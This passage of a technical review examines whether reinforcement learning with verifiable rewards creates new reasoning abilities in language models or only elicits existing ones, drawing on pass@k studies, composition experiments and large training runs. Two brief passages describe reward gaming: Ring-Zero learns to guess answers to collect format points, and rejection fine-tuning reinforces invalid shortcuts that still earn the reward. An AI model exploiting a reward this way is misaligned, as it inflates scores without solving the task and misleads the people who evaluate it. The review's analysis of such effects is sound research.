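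The losses came from a small group of problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Across the models, the solve rate fell to zero on only 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, but these problems explained the entire deficit at large k. Among the hardest problems that the starting models could solve, those that the trained models still solved typically became two to seven times easier.

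On the lost problems, the RL models nearly always finished their answers but kept reaching the same wrong result, which was often the starting model's most common mistake. They still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue. So RL had strengthened a wrong approach on a few problems while improving the model on most other hard ones.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

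A model that gets many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky answers inflate base models' scores at large k. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

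"Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs" compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked the reasoning in each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer. The RL model kept a clear lead at every k up to 1,024 under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model needed few attempts to find a correctly reasoned solution. On Minerva, the RL model showed no improvement.

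Lucky guessing probably explains some of the base models' successes on AIME problems, but it cannot explain most of their successes overall. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME problems chosen to be hard to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, excluding an ambiguous case, and the RL model to four of six. Starting models also caught up with RL models on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

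The automatic judge is another reason for caution, because it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and may be more likely to accept solutions written in a similar style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand and found it fairly reliable, but acknowledge that relying on it is a key limitation.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO favours sound reasoning even when it rewards only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for flawed ones. The average advantage is then about +1.5 for a sound solution and −0.4 for a flawed one. This helps explain how RL could make a model reason more carefully. But the model must already write some sound solutions, so the proof is also consistent with the elicitation view.

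### Longer training

According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggested that earlier RL runs were often limited to one subject and stopped before the model had really explored. ProRL trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, lists 2,000 steps for the first version and 3,000 in total for the second, which used 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, puzzles and instruction following. The run in which Yue and colleagues observed declining coverage lasted 450 steps.

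Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, tested both versions with very large numbers of attempts: 4,096 or 8,192 for mathematics, 1,024 to 16,384 for a collection of puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 for other tasks. The results for the second version were:

| Problems solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the RL model | 9 | 39 |
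| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither model | 127 | 666 |

The RL model solved 48 problems on which the starting model scored zero, but it lost 175 that the starting model could solve. Longer training therefore didn't prevent the loss of coverage, at least in this project. The gains were concentrated outside mathematics, which fits the developers' argument that RL can add more when it trains on a wider range of tasks.

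On some puzzles, the starting model caught up with or overtook the first ProRL version when both had many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks (a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a box-moving task and colouring graphs with 20 vertices), ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

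These three tasks are some of the better evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve in practice. However, a score of zero only sets an upper limit on the starting model's chance of success. If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n, which is roughly 0.15% for 2,048 attempts and 0.02% for 16,384.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts, SFT maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model led 41% to 36% with one attempt but trailed 55% to 67% with 256. The loss of coverage seems to come from how RL trains the model, not from further training in general.

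### Gains hidden by losses

Even when pass@256 falls, a model may have learned to solve some new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems. They made 20 passes through the training set, and the model generated eight answers per problem in each pass. Before training, the model failed 265 of 976 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, it solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of the 265 and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve before training.

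Many of the gains could be luck. If a model's success rate is unchanged and it produces one correct answer across two batches of 256 attempts, that answer is equally likely to be in either batch. Of the 70 early gains, 43 had only one correct answer and just three had five or more. Five correct answers would all fall in the trained model's batch by chance about 3% of the time. The losses are more convincing, since the base model had solved 91 of the 152 lost problems at least twice and 32 at least five times.

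Chen and colleagues explain the losses as overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256, and may make the model worse at other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

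They tested this explanation by training only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no reward signal from such problems, so they used a variant that makes every wrong answer less likely by giving it a negative reward. Training this way raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks, whereas training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower it.

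The experiment is better evidence of new solutions than the count of 70 problems. But penalising wrong answers shifts probability towards other answers the model might have written, without showing it what a correct solution looks like, so the gain probably comes from a wider search among existing approaches. A refined method that gives most weight to unsolved problems improved pass@256 over the base model by at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks and by 10 points, or three problems, on the 2025 AIME.

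### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@1 can rise simply because a model learns to answer before it runs out of tokens. Shan Yang separated this effect from real gains in accuracy by comparing 20 released RL models with their starting models. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all the starting models already wrote long reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times.

Shan Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

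- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the token limit.
- Reliability is the change in how often completed answers are correct.
- Reach is the RL model's score on problems for which the starting model completed all eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model failed in the same way. Both scores are averaged over the whole test set.

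For example, suppose a starting model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a score of 52%. If reach is zero, finishing contributes (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.65, or 19.5 points, and reliability contributes 0.50 × (0.65 − 0.60), or 2.5 points.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the total change in score, counting both gains and losses. Raising the token limit often helped the starting models as much as RL did. On problems where RL had improved both the finishing rate and the score at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% at that limit. The starting models scored 44% at the same limit and 80% at 64,000 tokens.

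When the starting models had enough tokens to finish their answers, most of the gain came from reliability. Sixteen of the RL models had trained at token limits where their starting models already finished at least 93% of their physics answers. On average, reliability added 3.2 points to these models' physics scores, and finishing more answers added 0.2. Shan Yang then used language models to look for the step that made an RL answer right and a starting model's answer wrong. The language models found 26 such steps in a random sample of problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's other answers, though it often failed to carry them through.

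Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At 16,000 tokens, there were 121 cases in which an RL model solved a physics problem that its starting model had failed in all eight completed attempts. Most did not hold up when Shan Yang checked them:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved the problem in 56 further attempts | 87 |
| Only the RL model solving it did not recur in new samples | 22 |
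| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The RL model had got the physics right and the starting model had not | 3 |

Another 23 cases came from tests at the RL models' own training limits, and two of them also held up. That brings the total to five of 144, or 3.5%. Two of the five came from ProRL's second version.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time. Subtracting the reverse cases removes much of this noise, but it also lets real gains and losses cancel out, as they can in pass@k. The follow-up checks are therefore more informative than the small value of reach, and they suggest that few of the apparent gains in physics were real.

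The definition also excludes problems that the starting model never solved but did not always finish. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for RL models whose starting models usually finished, and about a third for the others. Counting them would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL's second version, but reach would stay below 2 points for most of the models. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the RL models had solved.

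Two RL models that had trained with partial solutions or hints in their prompts did better on a harder set of 671 physics problems. In 19 cases, one of them solved a problem in at least half of its attempts when its starting model had failed all eight, and 13 of these cases held up when the solutions were read. RL may therefore add more when something other than the model's own sampling helps it reach a solution. But Shan Yang notes that both models had trained on the same problems, which could explain the result instead.

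To test this kind of help, Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics and supplied the physical set-up of difficult problems in five ways, such as hints or a teacher's solution. In the four cases that allowed a fair test, the model did not do clearly better on new problems than with plain RL. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they provide little evidence about long training.

### Improvement from random rewards

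Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the 21.4-point gain.

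The result depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model. The instruction-tuned Qwen model gained very little, and the base Qwen model's initial score was probably too low because the prompt format did not suit it.

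Researchers disagree about what caused the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when rewards are random. Qwen's relevant habit was reasoning in the style of computer code. Another possible cause is contamination: the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

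A more controlled experiment shows that earlier training matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later. It trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference must therefore come from what the model had learned during those 5 billion tokens.

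The gains from random rewards are strong evidence that RL draws out abilities Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, but they are much weaker evidence about RL in general. They are also a reason for caution about this model's other MATH-500 results, including those from power sampling. If the model had memorised some of the problems, recovering RL's gain without training would be easier on those than on unfamiliar ones.

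### What repeated sampling cannot show

A solution with a one-in-a-million probability is present in the starting model only in a weak sense, since the model would need about 690,000 attempts to have an even chance of producing it. If RL raises that probability to 50%, a user would reasonably say that the model has gained an ability. Any choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, sets a practical threshold at a success rate of very roughly 1/k, but no particular threshold separates eliciting an ability from creating one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution.

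Pass@k also doesn't show what changed inside the model. In the earlier recombination example, pass@256 on the problem that needed five corrections would rise from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the model gained no new feature.

Conversely, RL can build a new feature that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. Suppose a starting model solves a problem 5% of the time by luck, and RL builds a feature for detecting arithmetic errors that raises the success rate to 50%. Both models would have a pass@256 of almost 100%.

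## Experiments in which the pretraining data is known

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly which texts the Qwen base models learned from. If one of them solves a new kind of problem after RL, its pretraining data may already have contained many similar solutions. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing what a model learns before RL. Their results mostly support recombination, meaning that RL can teach a model to join known operations into procedures it practically never completed before, as long as it succeeds occasionally. There is much less evidence that RL can teach a model an operation it lacks.

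Some researchers pretrain a model from scratch on text they have generated or selected. This gives them full control over the pretraining data, but the models are small. Others take a released model and invent a task that its pretraining data is very unlikely to have included, such as arithmetic with made-up symbols. They teach the model the basic operations through SFT, leave out combinations of those operations, and then apply RL. Inventing a task requires less compute but gives researchers less control, because the released model's pretraining data probably included a great deal of text in which people carry out one step after another.

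### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings. For example, suppose f reverses a string and g adds a copy of its first letter to the end. f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns "tac" into "tact", so g(f("cat")) is "tact". The order matters, since f(g("cat")) is "ctac". A model could know both functions and still fail by applying them in the wrong order or stopping after the first.

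Yuan and colleagues first trained a model on single functions by having it imitate correct solutions. They then used RL to reward correct answers to problems with either one function or two. RL on two-function problems taught the model to compose functions in combinations it had not seen, including deeper compositions absent from the RL data. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic operations. They found neither kind of generalisation after next-token training on the same data.

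This looks like recombination, because the model had learned the individual functions before it learned to chain them. But it was a large pretrained model, so RL may have partly amplified a general tendency to work through nested operations.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used the same 24 functions and added ten routing rules, which determine the earlier outputs that each step receives. For example, a third step might use only the first step's output, or the first and second outputs together. They started from a model that had learned three-step compositions through SFT, gave it 300 steps of RL, and tested it on unseen four-step compositions:

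| Training after SFT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| RL on single operations | 14.8% |
| RL on three-step compositions | 42.6% |

Training on compositions was therefore much more useful than training on the separate operations. In another experiment, RL raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on three-step compositions the model had already seen, and from 22% to 55% on unseen ones. RL did not fully make up for functions missing from the SFT data. When that data left out four of them, accuracy on unseen compositions reached only 36% after RL, even though the RL problems used every function.

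Kong and colleagues argue that SFT presents operations to the model in fixed combinations, and that RL separates them into reusable parts. They prove that selecting rewarded answers makes a step more common if the model already takes that step sometimes and is more often correct when it does. For example, suppose a model carries the right intermediate result forward in 5% of its answers, and 40% of those answers are correct, compared with 10% of the others. The step then appears in 17% of the rewarded answers.

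Experiments on more familiar problems also suggest that models can apply what they learn about combining problems to longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that solving one required the answer to another. After RL on pairs of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RL.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could use arrangements of operations that it had not seen in training. It learned balanced expressions such as (7 − 3) × (4 + 2) before deeply nested ones, but it stayed unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as 2 × (3 + (4 + 5)), possibly because it writes from left to right and has to write the 2 before it has worked out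 the rest.

### Small gains per step multiply

As in the earlier example of a twelve-step solution, RL can also make long problems solvable by improving each step, without teaching composition at all. The table shows the chance of completing a whole solution if its steps are independent:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.000000003% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
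| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, a factor of 1.1, increases the chance that a 50-step solution succeeds from 0.5% to 61%, a factor of about 117.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this argument with invented algebra problems. In one system, each element is three letters, and the model adds two elements position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Adding "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

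RL raised the success rate to at least 12.5%, with an average of about 60%, on 22.6% of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before RL. In the RL models, accuracy on whole problems correlated well with the product of the accuracies on separate steps (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96).

Wang and colleagues conclude that RL gives models new capabilities, but this conclusion depends on their treating a problem as beyond a model if it fails 128 times. A model with 30% accuracy per step would solve a five-step problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts in some of their tests, and by that standard the model already had the ability before RL.

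These gains could come from reweighting alone, since each step only has to become more reliable. But RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

### Why practising the parts can fail

The multiplication argument assumes that a step is equally hard alone and inside a longer solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this is often false. Its experiments used tasks such as inserting and deleting values in a list or search tree. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, each for 30 GRPO updates.

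Training on single operations improved those operations but hardly helped with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest in a task that required the model to divide a list, process the parts separately and merge the results. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but on the whole task, the accuracy of the version trained only on those operations soon fell almost to zero as the lists grew longer. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

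He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failure. If practice covers the situations that arise in a 20-step task in the right proportions, an error rate of 1% per step leads to failure at most 20% of the time. If the task includes a situation that never came up during practice, such as choosing between two branches that are both ready, even perfect accuracy during practice doesn't guarantee any level of success on the task.

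This probably explains much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. In their algebra problems, each result was an element of the same kind as the inputs, so longer problems created few unfamiliar situations. Their models also had a lot of room to improve on single steps, whereas the models in the dividing and merging task had almost none. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a result closer to He and colleagues'. RL often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the improvement rarely carried over to problems that required combining two skills.

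Transfer was also weak when a task required a new operation. He et al. trained a model to build search trees from single numbers, then tested it on two-dimensional points, where building a tree requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension. The model improved only slightly on the new task, while training directly on that task helped much more. Learning to combine old operations therefore did not teach the model the new one. Because this experiment tested transfer, it does not show that RL cannot teach a new operation when the reward depends on it.

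### Choosing between known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked for new methods of reasoning and found none. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems that used the numbers 0 to 10, each with a made-up name. The numbers wrap round after 10, so 7 + 5 is 1. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

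Working forward is the natural way to find a result, and undoing the operations in reverse order is the natural way to find a starting number. Either method can solve both types of problem, but the less natural one involves building and solving an equation. Through SFT, the researchers taught one model to work forward, another to work backward, and a third to do both, with the method chosen at random for each example. They then used RL on longer problems, with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy before and after RL:

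| Method taught | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that could already use both methods learned within about 40 steps which one suited each problem. RL could also make an existing method far more reliable, as when the backward model rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. But neither model that started with only one method learned the other.

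That failure shows only that RL did not invent a method when almost nothing the model wrote pointed towards it. There are 11 possible answers, so random guessing is right 9.1% of the time, and the single-method models scored only 11% to 12% on the problems that did not suit them. So most of their rewards on those problems probably went to lucky guesses, which contain no information about a better method.

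Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition by chaining several problems together. When the SFT data included two-part chains, RL greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve it, even though the model could solve the parts separately. They note that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

Even when RL improves composition, the gain can come mainly from better ranking of answers the model already gives. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) used four standard benchmarks, including one in which models turn commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, GRPO raised a Llama model's score on unusually long commands from 11.9% to 18.5%, and its other scores by about four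 points or less. The improvement was mainly in the model's first answer, and with more attempts the SFT model did about as well.

### How many successes RL needs

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu argues that it matters both whether the starting model can carry out each operation and whether it ever produces a complete solution. A model can be able to carry out every operation and still never produce a complete solution.

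The test used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 58213 into 82135 and then 12135. Qu taught three small models both operations until they were essentially perfect at each, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. GRPO rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives accuracy on new sequences before and after RL:

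| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without examples, all three models failed all 64 attempts at every test problem, and RL helped only Gemma. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Its success rate could have been as low as one in about 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to improve on. This fits the theoretical results on coverage, and it suggests that Yuan and colleagues' models sometimes composed functions correctly before RL, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models almost never did.

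In Qu's experiments, some models learned the addition operation only inside mixed sequences. After 300 such examples, they still got almost every addition problem wrong when the operation appeared alone, yet they solved a few complete sequences, and RL raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Testing an operation in isolation can apparently fail to detect that a model has it.

### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

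Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the most tightly controlled case for recombination in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a 12-layer model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. Each rule replaced one letter with several, or several with one, and each rewriting step in the pretraining data applied exactly one rule. During RL, the model had to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, writing out each step. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

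If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". A macro turns "bae" into "a" in one step. A parallel step applies separate rules at the same time, such as turning "dffae" into "bc" by replacing "dff" with "b" and "ae" with "c".

The pretrained model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could solve problems from those groups within 16 attempts. The change happened in stages:

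1. RL first made the model better at applying single rules.
2. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500. Parallel steps became common later.
3. The model increasingly reused the macros it had found. By the end, most of the macros it wrote had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer with an invalid step could still earn it, and imitation then reinforced that step.

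GRPO also uses the failures. Its update strengthens a type of step roughly in proportion to

(share of correct answers that contain it) − (share of wrong answers that contain it)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 correct answers (50%) and 9 of the 12 wrong ones (75%). GRPO makes the shortcut less common because it appears in a smaller share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on all the correct answers, including the two that contain the shortcut.

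Pretraining affected which shortcuts RL could find. When the model had often seen several reductions in a row, macros appeared earlier and in greater numbers. A control model that saw reductions about as often overall, but less often in succession, developed far fewer shortcuts. The model therefore needed some experience of chaining the rules as well as knowledge of each one, which resembles the need for two-part examples in *Select and Improve*.

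The model could have memorised its macros as fixed strings, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a second experiment with Qwen3-4B. They used SFT to teach it to simplify circuits of logic gates by removing one gate at a time, then used GRPO on circuits that were too long for this method. Given 16 attempts per circuit, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40. The SFT model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

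The learned shortcuts worked with new variable names. The RL model also correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X (because "Y xor Y" is always false) in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that shortcut. This is good evidence against simple memorisation but weaker evidence that RL created the rule, because Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included the same identity in ordinary text about logic, even though the experiment gave the gates unfamiliar names.

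### Starting RL during pretraining

Results from small artificial tasks may not apply well to models that learn from ordinary text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and other text. They then trained copies saved at different points in pretraining with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL, using the same mathematics questions.

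After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. This figure somewhat overstates the typical gain, because RL failed in some runs at the earliest checkpoints and the researchers reported the successful ones.

RL improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but when applied after SFT, it improved pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL itself widens the range of problems a model can solve, and that the narrowing found in other studies results from the preceding SFT.

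This contrast arises partly because SFT had already produced a large gain in pass@32, which left less for the subsequent RL to add. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL and SFT followed by RL ended with similar pass@32 scores. The base model also needed eight worked examples in its prompt, while the trained models needed none, so some of the improvement could come from learning how to respond to a question.

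SFT also cannot fully explain narrowing, because Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell when they applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. However, that model's undisclosed pretraining data may have included text that resembles SFT examples. They also measured up to 256 attempts in that run, and a loss that appears only after a hundred attempts would not affect pass@32.

Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data made the gain from RL much larger on MATH, which has harder problems. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised its score before RL but did not substantially increase the gain from RL. The extra text presumably provided both better knowledge of mathematics and more practice at chaining steps, so this experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

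### Does a new composition need a new representation?

Even when RL only recombines operations the model already has, the model may need new features to carry out the combination. How much the network must change internally depends partly on whether the model writes down intermediate results.

In the earlier example, g(f("cat")), if the model writes "tac" before continuing, the intermediate result is in the text, so the network only has to apply one known function at a time and keep track of which comes next. Strengthening an existing tendency to work step by step could be enough to solve such problems.

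If the model has to write "tact" immediately, its activations must carry "tac" from the layers that compute f to the layers that compute g. Layers run in a fixed order, so if the layers that compute g come first, "tac" arrives too late for them to use, and training would have to build another version of g in later layers. Those later layers could then contain features they did not have before, even though the model could already compute g.

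The macros Abdulsalam and colleagues found are the best candidates for this kind of change, because the model skips a step it used to write. It might compute "bc" internally on the way from "bae" to "a", or it might have learned to recognise "bae" as a unit and never compute "bc". The written answer would be the same in both cases.

None of the main experiments on composition can distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers studied what the models wrote and not their activations. Abdulsalam and colleagues came closest by checking every written step against the grammar. Kong and colleagues infer from accuracy on new combinations that RL extracts reusable modules. That inference is reasonable, but several different internal arrangements could produce the same accuracy.

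The letter-rewriting model would be a good place to look for new features because it has only 12 layers and a 20-letter alphabet, and researchers know every rule and every possible intermediate result. They could train a simple classifier to detect "bc" in the RL-trained model's activations while it turns "bae" into "a", then apply the same classifier to the pretrained model reading the same text. If the classifier detected "bc" only after RL, and removing the "bc" direction broke the macro, that would be much better evidence of a new feature than any accuracy score.

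## Very large training runs and systems trained without human text

Most internal comparisons have used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short RL runs. Larger runs could plausibly change a model more, because a bigger model can explore better and a longer run gives it more time to move away from its starting point. For these runs, though, researchers have mostly published the models' outputs and scores, and neither is a reliable guide to their internal features.

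### RL on a trillion-parameter base model

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. As with R1-Zero, the reward covered only the final answer and the format. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 AIME. A 104-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps.

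The team then fine-tuned the original base model on short, correct answers from the RL model and ran two more stages of RL. Without human demonstrations, the model began to divide its work into numbered steps, check its results, try several approaches to one problem, make remarks such as "brain fart", and guess when it seemed to be running out of room. The 104-billion-parameter model had needed a specially designed reward before it structured and checked its work.

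Tang and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with selected answers and do not report how often the base model wrote similar things, so it is hard to say how new the behaviours were. They trace the slang to internet forums in the pretraining data. The guessing follows from the reward, which gave one point for the format and one for a correct answer. A finished guess in the right format with a 5% chance of being correct earned 1.05 points on average, while an answer cut off at the limit earned nothing.

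A model that skips SFT can still have seen examples of careful reasoning during pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining data for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The timing of R1-Zero's changes also depended on DeepSeek's settings. The word "wait" became much more common after about step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

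Ring-Zero's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a period of sharpening. This is a better result than ProRL's, which lost more problems than it gained. But the base model tended to write short answers, and the researchers raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the first stage, so the early rise may have happened because the model learned to write long enough solutions to some problems.

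Despite these gains, Tang and colleagues call pretraining a "rigid upper bound". They argue that RL can explore only with the base model's knowledge, so it cannot produce a mathematical concept or proof technique that was absent from the pretraining data. They did not test this by removing a technique from the data, and the plateau in pass@1024 could also come from the training problems or the length limit, both of which they list as constraints. The strict version of the claim seems too strong, because RL produced shortcuts absent from the pretraining data in the letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, although the model built them from rules it already knew.

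### Reasoning in two languages

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese because its base model's pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. The mixing is often cited instead as an example of RL leading a model away from human habits.

The evidence that keeping language consistent reduces performance is also weaker than it seems. DeepSeek tested its language reward, which is the share of words in the target language, on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as RL continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

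Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English at different stages of training. The table gives the share of answers with at least one switch when the models solved MATH500 problems in Chinese:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 8.8% |
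| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% |
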